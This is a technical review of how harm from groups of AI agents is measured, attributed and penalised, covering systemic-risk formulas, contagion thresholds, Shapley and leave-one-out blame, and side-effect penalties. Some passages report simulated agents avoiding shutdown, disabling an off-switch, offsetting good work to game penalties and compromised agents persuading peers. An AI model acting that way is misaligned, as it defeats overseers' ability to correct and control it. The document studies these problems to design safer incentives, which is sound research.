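mismatch = (activation × reach) − (effectiveness × containment)

The mismatch is activation times reach, minus effectiveness times containment. Activation is how much of the agent's reach comes into play, and effectiveness is how well the controls work; both depend on conditions. In one illustration, reach is 1 and containment is 1.5. In calm conditions, the mismatch is 0.3 × 1 − 1.0 × 1.5 = −1.2, so the controls are more than adequate. Under stress, the permissions and controls are the same, but agents use more of their permissions and reviewers fall behind, so the mismatch rises to 2.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.6. For harm that nobody can reverse, Nagaraj and Lee subtract nothing for containment, because a review cannot help after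 the event.

Running many agents might seem to reduce risk by spreading it. This works when their failures are independent, but agents built on the same foundation model, the large general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular jobs, can all fail at once. Nagaraj and Lee write each agent's harm as

harm = J + ξ

where J is the same for every agent and ξ is that agent's own random harm. A shared failure, such as a faulty update, happens with probability p and adds M to each agent's harm. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

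M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

where μ is the average of ξ. (The formula holds when p is no larger than 1 − τ.) With M = 1, p = 3 per cent, μ = 0.15 and τ = 95 per cent, the expected loss is 0.18 but the floor is 0.75. It is so much higher because the shared failure accounts for three fifths of the worst 5 per cent of cases. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752.

Without the shared failure, the expected shortfall would fall from about 0.60 for a single agent to about 0.16 for 2,048 agents. With the shared failure, adding agents leaves the average at 0.75, and the total harm in bad cases grows in proportion to the number of agents. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any one model before something goes wrong.

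Systemic risk may remain even when agents use different models. In another version of their theory, no two agents share a model, but they all copy one another more when conditions are bad. If each agent passes on 10 per cent of its peers' average harm in calm periods and 60 per cent under stress, expected shortfall is 0.29, compared with an expected loss of 0.17. Nobody has tested whether AI agents do copy one another more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for finance professionals. That suggests a low starting level of copying, although models told to maximise profit followed the crowd when doing so paid.

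### The threshold for contagion

Harm can also spread from agent to agent, for example through stolen passwords or shared tools. Let c be the average number of agents that each agent connects to, and q the chance that a compromised agent passes the problem along any one connection. Their product,

β = c × q

is the average number of further agents that each compromised agent affects. Below β = 1, an outbreak dies out after reaching a few agents. Above 1, it can spread through a large share S of the whole group, given by

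S = 1 − e^(−βS)

The right-hand side is the chance that at least one of an agent's harmful connections leads to a compromised agent. Researchers call this sudden change a percolation threshold, a term from the study of how liquid flows through porous material.

Suppose each agent has four connections. If problems pass along a connection 20 per cent of the time, β is 0.8 and outbreaks stay small. At 30 per cent, β is 1.2 and a large outbreak reaches 31 per cent of the agents. At 50 per cent, β is 2 and a large outbreak reaches 80 per cent of them. If a designer bases the charge on experience below the threshold, it could be far too low, because a few extra connections would have seemed harmless.

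Dividing the agents into isolated groups limits the damage. With β = 2 and 16 equal groups, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches at most 5 per cent of all agents, though an attacker who starts one in every group gets back to 80 per cent. The groups also have to be isolated in every relevant way. A compromised agent can persuade others to act by sending them convincing messages, and firewalls designed to stop technical attacks may let those messages through. If technical links contribute 0.8 to β and persuasion contributes 0.4, a group that passes a technical inspection can still be above the threshold. (Adding the two assumes that an agent persuaded to do harm can then spread it by both routes.)

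*Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) reviews Gai and Kapadia's model of bank lending, in which adding links between banks first makes large cascades of defaults more likely, then less likely. Each bank divides a fixed amount of lending among its borrowers, so once it has enough borrowers, no single default can bring it down. Near the highest number of links at which large cascades still happen, they are rare but take down almost the whole system. AI agents may not get the protection that banks get from spreading their lending, because a stolen password is no less dangerous when an agent has more connections.

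Caccioli reports that simulations using real interbank networks typically produce little contagion through defaults alone. DebtRank, a later measure, counts the damage that spreads before any bank defaults. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers in their examples and regard estimating the real ones as largely unsolved, since there may have been only one failure across a whole group of agents, or none.

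### Why rare events are hard to measure

When history offers no data, designers can simulate a system many times and count the collapses. If a collapse has probability p, the standard error of the estimate after n independent runs, as a fraction of p, is

relative error = √( (1 − p) / (n × p) )

Estimating the probability of a 1-in-10,000 collapse with a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes about a million simulation runs. That many runs produce about 100 collapses, with a standard deviation of about 10. With only 10,000 runs, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing no collapse, in which case a designer might conclude that no charge was necessary.

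Measuring one agent's effect on the probability of collapse takes far more simulation runs than measuring the probability itself. Suppose an agent raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1.01 in 10,000. Measuring that difference to within 10 per cent takes about 20 billion runs with the agent and 20 billion without it. Using the same random events in both sets can greatly reduce the number, but the designer has to repeat the measurement whenever training changes how the agents behave.

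Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making the rare event common in the simulation and then correcting for this. If f is the real probability of a run and g is its probability in the altered simulation, each collapse counts as f/g instead of 1:

estimated p = average of (1 if the system collapses, otherwise 0) × f/g

Suppose a market can collapse only if a shared data supplier fails. The supplier fails in 1 run out of 1,000, and the market collapses in one in ten of those runs. The designer makes the supplier fail in half of all runs, so that 5 per cent of runs end in collapse. Each collapse is weighted by 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is 0.05 × 0.002, or 1 in 10,000. Reaching an error of 10 per cent takes about 1,900 runs instead of a million.

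The estimate is accurate only if the model is. If the supplier really fails once in 200 runs, the true risk is five times the estimate, and the simulation would not reveal the error. The method can also miss causes of collapse that the designer did not think to make more common. Suppose traders copying one another cause a collapse in 2 of every 10,000 runs in which the supplier works normally. The true risk is then about 3 in 10,000. But 1,900 runs would probably include no such collapse, and the designer would report 1 in 10,000 with a small margin of error.

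SRISK partly avoids the problem by using a milder crisis. Markets fall by 10 per cent in a month often enough to provide some data, but a firm's losses in such a month may be a poor guide to its losses in a complete collapse. Nagaraj and Lee recommend assuming a range of probabilities for shared failures and checking how much the result changes. In their example, raising p from 1 to 5 per cent raises the floor from 0.35 to 1.15, so a charge based on the floor would more than triple.

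### Harms without a market price

Trading losses are already measured in money, but the harm has no set monetary value when agents fill the internet with false articles, or mislead customers until they stop trusting honest sellers too. The penalty formula still requires these harms to be expressed in the same units as the agent's reward.

Economists can value a harm by asking people what they would pay to avoid it, inferring its value from what people already do, or calculating the cost of repairing it. Suppose an agent earns 5 from each misleading message it sends. Customers say they would pay 3 to avoid receiving one, while correcting the false impression would cost 8. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the messages remain profitable if the harm is valued at 3 but not if it is valued at 8.

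Each method has errors. What people say they would pay depends on their income, so the same harm can be given a lower value in a poor community. People tend to demand more money to accept a harm than they would pay to avoid it. Someone who believes a false article would pay nothing to be rid of it. Spending on reliable news shows what it is worth to subscribers, but not what others gain from living among well-informed people. The cost of a correction leaves out the harm to people who never see it.

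A fixed penalty per item can also be wrong because the harm from each item can depend on how many came before it. Readers can check a few false articles against accurate ones, but after enough false articles they may stop believing the accurate ones too.

Underpricing one harm can lead to more total harm than charging for none. Suppose an agent can do a job in two ways. One earns a reward of 12 but leaks personal data, doing harm of 6. The other earns 11 but misleads people, doing harm of 10. Without any charges, the agent leaks the data. If the designer correctly charges 6 for the leak but only 2 for misleading people, the net rewards become 6 and 9. The agent then misleads people, and the harm rises from 6 to 10.

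Nagaraj and Lee keep different types of harm separate and set a limit for each. This avoids converting a breach of privacy into money, but someone still has to choose the limits. Training on a penalty still requires a conversion, because the reward is a single number. A designer can at least try several penalties and see where the agent's behaviour changes. The agent that earns 5 from each misleading message stops sending them if the penalty is above 5, so the designer needs to know whether the correct penalty is 3 or 8, but not whether it is 8 or 80.

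## Dividing a joint harm among agents

Expected shortfall and similar measures give one number for a whole group, but training requires a separate number for each agent. Most methods of dividing a harm estimate what would have happened without a particular agent, but they differ in what they assume about the other agents.

### Leave-one-out contributions and Shapley values

Suppose three agents can each gain 50 by taking a risky action. If only one of them acts, outsiders lose nothing. If two or more act, outsiders lose 120 in total. The agents could be funds that each want to sell a large holding, in a market that can absorb one such sale but not two.

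An agent's leave-one-out contribution is the harm that occurred minus the harm that would have occurred without its action:

leave-one-out contribution of i = H(all who acted) − H(all who acted except i)

Suppose outsiders lose 120 when at least two of three agents act, and each agent is charged the amount by which its action increases the loss, given what the others do. If all three act, removing any one leaves the loss at 120, so each contribution is 120 − 120 = 0 and nobody pays. If only two act, removing either one prevents the loss, so each pays 120 and together they pay twice the harm.

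The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another method in 1953. Imagine that the agents act one after another, and note how much the harm grows as each one joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of that growth over all the orders in which the agents could join:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [ H(i and those before it) − H(those before it) ]

In the example, the loss of 120 always occurs when the second agent joins. Three agents can join in six orders, and each agent comes second in two of them, so each has a Shapley value of 120 × 2/6 = 40. If only two agents act, each comes second in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 60.

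| Agents acting | Total for everyone | Leave-one-out charge per acting agent | What it keeps | Shapley charge per acting agent | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | −20 | 120 | −70 | 60 | −10 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The best outcome is for one agent to act, and neither rule then gives a second agent a reason to join. But if all three are already acting, neither rule gives any of them a reason to stop. An agent that stops gets nothing, while one that continues keeps 50 under leave-one-out charges and 10 under Shapley charges. Agents that start out acting could therefore keep acting, for a total of 30 instead of 50.

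An advantage of leave-one-out charges is that when one agent changes its action, its net reward changes by exactly as much as the total for everyone. If one of the three agents stops, it loses 50, and the total also falls by 50, because outsiders lose 120 anyway. (The Clarke payment, which economists use in auctions and decisions about public projects, rests on a similar comparison.) Given what the others are doing, each agent is right to continue. Reducing the number of active agents from three to one requires two to stop, and the charge gives neither of them a reason to stop first.

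Leave-one-out attribution, which charges each agent for the harm that its removal would have prevented, is a particular problem for AI agents because developers often run many copies of the same model, and removing any one copy may make no difference. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for useful work. If three language-model agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14, each has a leave-one-out contribution of zero, while the Shapley value gives each a third of the 14. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which traces a financial agent's losses to its own decisions and to faulty messages, uses Shapley values for the same reason. When either of two faults would have been enough to cause a loss, each fault is assigned half of it.

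Shapley values treat every agent as separate, even if one company runs several of them. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares them with two variants. The Owen value averages over the orders in which groups of agents join, and then over the orders within each group. If one company runs two of our three agents, the Owen value charges those two 60 each and the third nothing, since the company's agents would cause the loss on their own. The Myerson value accounts for which agents can communicate. If agents A and C can reach each other only through B, the assumption is that they cannot cause the joint loss without B, so the Myerson value charges B 80 and the others 20 each. The charges for the same loss can therefore differ considerably depending on how the designer describes the group.

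### Difference rewards

In research on training teams of agents, the leave-one-out contribution is called a difference reward and usually applies to a benefit rather than a harm. Wolpert and Tumer introduced it in 1999. It measures how much each agent's own action added, which a reward shared by the whole team cannot do.

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tested difference rewards on simulated fires. Eight agents, representing hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. The simulator can return to any moment and replay the next step without one agent's firefighting, keeping the randomness in the fire's spread the same. That agent's reward is the amount of extra burning in the replay.

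Agents trained on a shared reward had a burn score of 26.6 per cent, which reflects how long each part of the map burned. The score fell to 24.7 per cent with a simple reward for working next to the fire, and to 20.9 per cent with difference rewards. Moghaddasi trained each version eight times, and difference rewards did best every time.

Few real systems allow such replays, so developers often train a second network, called a critic, to estimate each agent's contribution. Moghaddasi's critics predicted more than 90 per cent of the variation in the team's results, but the contributions they assigned to single actions were 9 to 42 times larger than those measured by replay. Agents trained on these estimates did no better than agents with a shared reward. A contribution is often a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either number can be larger than the contribution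 itself. Penalties based on such inflated estimates could deter many worthwhile actions.

Even with a simulator, both versions of an event must use the same random draws. When Moghaddasi let the fire spread differently in the two versions, the variance of the estimated contributions rose 934-fold, and almost half of the estimates had the wrong sign.

An agent that treats the same cells the same way as a teammate receives no reward, for the same reason that our three agents receive no penalty. A variant called D++ adds imaginary copies of an agent instead of removing it. It was designed for tasks that give a reward only when several agents work together, but it could also help with harms that have a threshold. If only one of our three agents is acting, adding a copy of it reveals the loss of 120 before it happens.

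Removing an agent can also change what the others do. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each examine one region of an image and another agent combines their findings. If one agent's findings are missing, the combining agent may partly make up for them. The change in the result then depends on both the value of the missing findings and the combining agent's ability to compensate.

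Difference rewards take much less computation than Shapley values, which is why *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses them to train language models. With 20 agents, calculating difference rewards takes 20 extra runs, each with one agent removed. An exact Shapley calculation has to cover every subset of the agents, and there are more than a million subsets.

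### Attributing a crisis to single actions

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate a Shapley value for every action in a simulation to estimate when a crisis began and which agents drove it. They studied three simulations with language-model agents: an economy in which agents decide whether to work and how much to spend, a stock market, and a social network. They defined a crisis as the point when the volatility of inflation or share prices, or the polarisation of opinions, passed a threshold set by experts.

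For each crisis, Tang and colleagues reran the simulation many times, keeping some of the actions and replacing the rest with safe ones, such as holding a portfolio unchanged. A typical run of the economy had 10 agents and 34 steps, or about 340 actions, so an exact calculation would take an impossible 2³⁴⁰ or so reruns. They instead put the actions in 1,000 random orders and added them one at a time in each, which takes about 340,000 reruns.

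They checked this shortcut's accuracy on runs with only four agents and five steps, for which they could also calculate the exact values. They compared the two sets by cosine similarity, which is 1 when both are in the same proportions. It averaged more than 0.99 for every language model with 1,000 orders, but was as low as 0.66 with ten. This is encouraging, although the main experiments had more than ten times as many actions as these runs.

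A more basic limitation is that the actions that are not replaced stay the same whatever happens earlier in the rerun. If a trader's large sale caused others to panic, replacing that sale removes its direct effect on the price but leaves the panic selling in place. The method could therefore understate the role of agents that contribute to harm mainly by influencing other agents.

Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives a crisis. They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all agents contribute equally and close to 1 when one agent in a large group contributes everything. Its average ranged from 0.43 to 0.61 in the economy and the market, and from 0.33 to 0.40 in the social network. These figures show less concentration than the conclusion suggests, so charging only the one or two worst agents would miss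 much of the risk. In a group of ten, the coefficient would be 0.5 if five agents contributed equally and the other five contributed nothing. In the social network, which had 20 agents, 0.37 would correspond to about 13 equal contributors.

The delay between cause and crisis differed much more between the simulations. Depending on the language model, most of the risk in the economy had built up 16 to 27 steps before the crisis, out of an average of 34. The delay was 3 to 22 per cent of the run in the market and at most 2 per cent in the social network. If agents in the economy were penalised only when the crisis arrived, they might have trouble learning which of their many earlier actions to avoid. A designer who can attribute the risk to single actions can penalise those actions directly.

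As a test, Tang and colleagues removed the three actions with the highest Shapley values from each run. This reduced the risk in the market by 17 to 53 per cent, while removing three random actions changed it by about 1 per cent. In the economy, the risk fell by 12 to 46 per cent with four of the language models but rose by 32 per cent with the fifth, Qwen-Plus. Removing random actions from the Qwen-Plus runs raised the risk by 86 per cent. A Shapley value averages an action's effect over many combinations of actions, so it can be high even if the action mattered little in the combination that occurred.

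Some actions reduced the risk and received negative values. If a designer used these values as charges, agents would gain reward for such actions and might learn to look for risks they could reduce.

### RECON: from blame to penalties

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, turn blame into penalties to change what robots do. Their method, RECON, is for robots that do little or no harm alone but cause problems together. For example, several warehouse robots carrying large shelves through the same narrow corridor can block it for human workers.

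Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central monitor, which needs a model of the side effects, then calculates a joint penalty R(s) for each situation s. RECON finds the lowest joint penalty that robot i could have achieved if only it had differed in some relevant way, such as by carrying a smaller shelf. It then calculates

bᵢ = ½ × ( R_max + R(s) − lowest penalty robot i could have achieved )

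Bᵢ = R(s) × bᵢ / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

R_max is the largest possible joint penalty, and Bᵢ is robot i's share of the actual joint penalty. The full formula also includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. The robots then plan again, reducing their penalties only as far as their tasks allow.

When all three agents act, none of them could have lowered the penalty alone, so these equations give each agent a b of 60 and a share of 40, the same as its Shapley value. When two act, b is 120 for each of them but still 60 for the idle agent, because R_max counts towards every agent's blame. The two active agents then have shares of 48 each, and the idle agent has a share of 24 even though it did nothing.

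Subtracting these shares from the agents' rewards at λ = 1 would work less well than either of the other rules. A second agent would gain 50 − 48 = 2 by joining the first, so even the best outcome would no longer be stable. Rustagi and Saisubramanian do not subtract penalties from task rewards in this way, but a designer who wanted to do so would have to change the formula.

RECON reduced side effects more than difference rewards did in all three simulated settings, even though only half of the robots changed their plans. In these settings, underwater robots carried chemical samples that could damage coral, kitchen robots carried food near smelly garbage bins, and warehouse robots carried shelves through corridors. With 100 robots, the calculation took about 4 minutes in the underwater setting, 12 minutes in the warehouse and nearly three and a half hours in the kitchen.

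In a test with two physical robots, side effects occurred in 40 per cent of situations when there was no penalty, 39 per cent with difference rewards and 10 per cent with an extended version of RECON. The extended version had also learned to predict penalties in new situations. The difference-reward version had not, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from the blame formula.

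The simulated penalties rose most steeply with the first few robots and then levelled off. That makes sense for a blocked corridor, where an eleventh robot adds little harm, but it means the simulations did not include a sudden collapse at a threshold.

### Degrees of causal responsibility

Courts often use a "but-for" test, under which an action caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without that action. When all three of our agents act, no single action passes this test, because the harm would still have occurred if only that agent had not acted. Any two actions pass it together, because the harm would not have occurred if both agents had not acted.

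Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn such results into a numerical degree of responsibility. An agent's degree is 1/k, where k is the smallest number of actions, including the agent's own, that would have to change to prevent the outcome. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, six votes would have to change, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, one vote would be enough, so each of the six who voted for the winner has a degree of 1. When our three agents all act, two of them would have to stop, so each has a degree of 1/2.

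These degrees need not add up to 1. If a designer charged each agent its degree multiplied by the harm, the three agents would be charged 60 each, or 180 in total for a harm of 120. Each agent gains only 50, so agents would have a reason to stop until only one was left. This rule overcharges the group, but it removes the bad outcome that Shapley charges leave in place. It works because two agents stopping would save outsiders 120, or 60 per agent that stops, which is the right amount to compare with each agent's gain. The argument depends on the agents being alike and the harm having a single threshold.

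The rule is less suitable when agents differ. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives a three-player case in which players 1 and 3 are responsible as a pair, and so are players 2 and 3. Each player has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. If either pair could cause a harm by acting together, the Shapley value would assign two thirds of the harm to player 3 and one sixth to each of the others.

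An agent may also not know whether its action will do harm. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a firing squad of ten in which only one marksman has a live bullet and nobody knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame is an agent's expected responsibility given what it knows. Over many repetitions, the average charge would be the same under either measure, but a charge based on blame would vary less and so might be easier to learn from.

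Causes are harder to identify when agents react to one another. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and kills the victim by poisoning the wine. Under an influential definition by Halpern and Pearl, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have neutralised the poison there. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, and the victim would still have died. The definition gives the wrong answer because it holds the assassin's action fixed, much as the reruns by Tang and colleagues hold later actions fixed.

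Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. They compared it with existing definitions in the card game Goofspiel. Correcting the problems they had identified changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the attribution method. Identifying the causes also takes a lot of computation, so *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) looks for them using Monte Carlo tree search, a technique common in game-playing programs.

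An agent can sometimes reduce its degree of responsibility by behaving worse. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink but would have tried again later had he not done so. Preventing the death would then require changing two actions, so the assassin's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by not letting an agent's own backup plans reduce its degree of responsibility.

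An agent can be at fault for failing to act. *AUDITA* (2026) tests attribution methods on incidents that include such failures. In 74 of the incidents, methods that remove one action at a time always assigned blame to the only agent that had acted, which was innocent. Shapley values spread the blame among several agents, including some that had done nothing wrong, because they do not account for who had a duty to prevent the harm. *AUDITA*'s proposed system made no errors on these incidents, but someone has to specify each agent's duties.

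### Whether a fair division gives the right incentive

The main argument for Shapley values is that they are fair. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) imagine 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too, and the fish die. His own choice makes almost no difference to the probability that the fish die, so an individual measure gives him almost no blame, even though the group is clearly at fault.

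Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the blame of the group. It depends on how far the group could have reduced the chance of the harm by coordinating, and on how costly that would have been. Fishermen who have no common language deserve little blame, while fishermen who could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing deserve a lot. Friedenberg and Halpern then set three conditions for dividing this blame:

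- The shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- Swapping the agents' names makes no difference.
- If an agent adds at least as much blame to every possible group in one case as in another, its share is at least as large.

Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions, but none of them concerns how agents will respond to a charge. In the three-agent example, dividing the harm equally fails to deter the agents because each one's share of 40 is less than its gain of 50. If each action were worth only 30, Shapley charges would make agents stop until only one was still acting. Leave-one-out charges would still be zero when all three acted, so all three would continue, for an overall net loss of 30.

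Shapley charges can also fall when an agent does more harm. Suppose agent A can do its job by method X or method Y, which it values equally, and agent B acts either way.

| | A uses X | A uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if only A acts | 10 | 0 |
| Harm if only B acts | 6 | 6 |
| Harm if both act | 10 | 12 |
| A's leave-one-out charge | 4 | 6 |
| A's Shapley charge | 7 | 3 |

Since B always acts, X does less harm than Y. But A's Shapley charge is lower for Y, because half of the calculation covers the case where B does not act. The leave-one-out charge is correctly lower for X.

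In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study how to divide blame for a team's shortfall, the difference between its best possible result and its actual one. They want an agent never to receive more blame for switching to a policy that is at least as good for the team, as long as the other agents do not change theirs. They prove that no method can guarantee this while also meeting three fairness conditions: the blame adds up to the whole shortfall, agents with equal contributions get equal blame, and agents that contribute nothing get none.

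They also found the problem in a simulation in which one agent could override another's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. The overriding agent planned its interventions using a prediction of how the other would behave. Under Shapley values, it did not receive the least blame when its prediction was correct, though it did under a version of the leave-one-out method.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For every possible group of agents, it calculates how much the group could have improved the result by changing its behaviour. It divides this improvement equally among the members who can make a difference in at least one group, then averages each agent's shares over all the groups.

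When our three agents all act, the total is 30 instead of 50, so the shortfall is 20. No agent could have reduced the shortfall alone, but any two could have recovered the full 20 by stopping. Average participation assigns each agent blame of 3.8, compared with 6.7 under the Shapley value and zero under the leave-one-out method. The total blame it assigns never exceeds the shortfall, and it satisfies a weaker version of the incentive condition. But here it leaves more than 40 per cent of the shortfall unassigned. In experiments with four agents, it assigned less blame as more agents had to cooperate to improve the result.

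Charges used only in training do not have to add up to the total harm, because nobody receives the money. The total matters more when operators have to compensate victims. Friedenberg and Halpern describe how courts sometimes hold several defendants "jointly and severally liable", which lets a victim recover the full damages from any one of them. That defendant can then try to recover some of the money from the others. They also cite Ferey and Dehez, who found that Shapley values divided damages reasonably in such disputes and agreed with some earlier court decisions. So a designer could train agents on a charge that gives the right incentive, and use Shapley values to divide the cost of compensation among their operators.

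## Inaction and the choice of baseline

To calculate how much harm an action did, a designer has to decide what the agent would have done instead. A designer who always chooses inaction, which seems the natural baseline, can never penalise an agent for failing to act, even when doing nothing is dangerous.

Much of the theory comes from research on side effects between 2018 and 2022, most of it on single agents in small simulated worlds. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues split a penalty into a baseline and a measure, d, of how far the actual situation departs from that baseline. In the penalty formula, d replaces the harm attributed to the agent.

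### Five baselines

| Baseline | The comparison is with the world as it... | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | was when the agent began | The agent pays for changes that others make |
| Inaction from the start | would be if the agent had never acted | The agent can gain by undoing its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Some delayed harm goes uncharged |
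| Known safe action | would be if the agent had done something experts consider safe | Someone has to choose a safe action for each situation |
| Duty | would be if the agent had done what it was obliged to do | Someone has to assign the duties |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the first three in grid worlds, simple simulations on a board of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent penalised for lost possibilities relative to the starting state therefore takes the dish off the belt, a behaviour called interference. A trading agent penalised for any fall in prices since the morning would likewise have a reason to stop others from selling, even if bad news justified the fall.

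A baseline of inaction from the start solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another. In a second world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure, and the agent is penalised for it at every step. Its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

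*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction to prevent offsetting. The penalty applies to each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the action later. But a simple version misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Designers can correct this by simulating what would follow from the action and from inaction, and comparing the results.

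Even this correction is incomplete, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The simulation predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalised when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase also breaks in the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

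They therefore recommend returning to the baseline of inaction from the start, under which the agent gains by closing the door. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an earlier action, and neither baseline can distinguish good undoing from bad. They suggest using the task reward to make this distinction. If the agent earns its reward for every moment that the vase is intact, rather than for lifting it, the agent no longer gains by putting it back.

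Both kinds of inaction can also make the baseline too lenient. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, an agent that runs a power grid could do any harm smaller than a blackout without penalty. Following the road would be a better baseline for the driver, but such a baseline has to be worked out separately for each task. Tang and colleagues had experts choose the safe actions for their simulations.

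### Relative reachability

The simplest measure of departure asks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. It treats every irreversible action alike, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which averages the loss of access over all possible situations s:

d = average over all s of max( R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0 )

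R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. It is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps required and γ is a discount factor such as 0.99, or zero if the agent cannot get there. With γ = 0.99, a situation 10 steps away in the baseline has an R of 0.90. If the agent's action makes it 20 steps away, R falls to 0.82 and the loss is 0.09 (calculated from unrounded values). If the action makes it unreachable, the loss is 0.90.

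In a third grid world, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner permanently, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so the simple measure gave both the maximum penalty and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer one under all three baselines. But relative reachability did not correct the problems caused by a bad baseline. The agent still took the sushi when the baseline was the starting state, and in most versions it put the vase back when the baseline was inaction from the start. Stepwise inaction was the only baseline with which every version of relative reachability passed all three tests.

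The exact calculation covers every pair of situations, so it is feasible only in tiny worlds. The 2020 paper instead used a sample of possible future tasks. The agent earned extra reward for remaining able to do the tasks that would also have been possible under the baseline. With a neural network estimating that ability, side effects fell from 1 per run to 0.12 and 0.22 in two simple worlds, from 2 to 0.53 in one box-pushing puzzle, and from 3 to 1.04 in another. The agent interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per run without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

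### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced reachable situations with goals. A designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it is not asked to pursue, and the agent pays for changing its ability to achieve them:

penalty = Σ | Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing) | / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ(action) is the total reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. An action that changes their values to 4 and 13 has a penalty of (6 + 3) / 20 = 0.45.

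The goals can be random, because a broken machine or a wedged crate gets in the way of many goals. Turner and colleagues used 30 random goals, though as few as five were enough. An agent with this penalty, a stepwise inaction baseline and a perfect model of its surroundings behaved as intended in all five grid worlds tested. An agent with relative reachability and a baseline of inaction from the start failed in two of them, putting a rescued vase back on the belt in one and disabling its own off-switch in the other.

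The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown leaves an agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. But the same rule also penalises useful changes. If an action doubled the value of both auxiliary goals from 10 to 20, its penalty would be 20 / 20 = 1, the same as if it had reduced both to zero. An agent that could repair a broken network might therefore not do so, to avoid the penalty.

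*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the basic idea but allows any scoring function in place of the Q values. It also adjusts the penalty weight while the agent is running, rather than fixing it in advance, which gives a formal guarantee on how often the agent breaks the rules.

### Considerate reinforcement learning

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the acting agent itself can still do, which is a poor guide to the harm it does to others. If an agent takes the only key to a shared building, others can no longer get in, but the agent still can, so its own abilities have hardly changed. The 2020 survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* listed side effects among several agents as an open problem.

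Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead count how well other agents can do in the situation that the first agent leaves behind. When the agent finishes its task, its total reward is roughly

α₁ × own reward + α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final situation)

V(final situation) is the reward another agent could expect from then on. Because the designer may not know what others want, the formula averages over several possible versions of V, each weighted by its probability P(V). The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set the weight on the agent itself and on everyone else.

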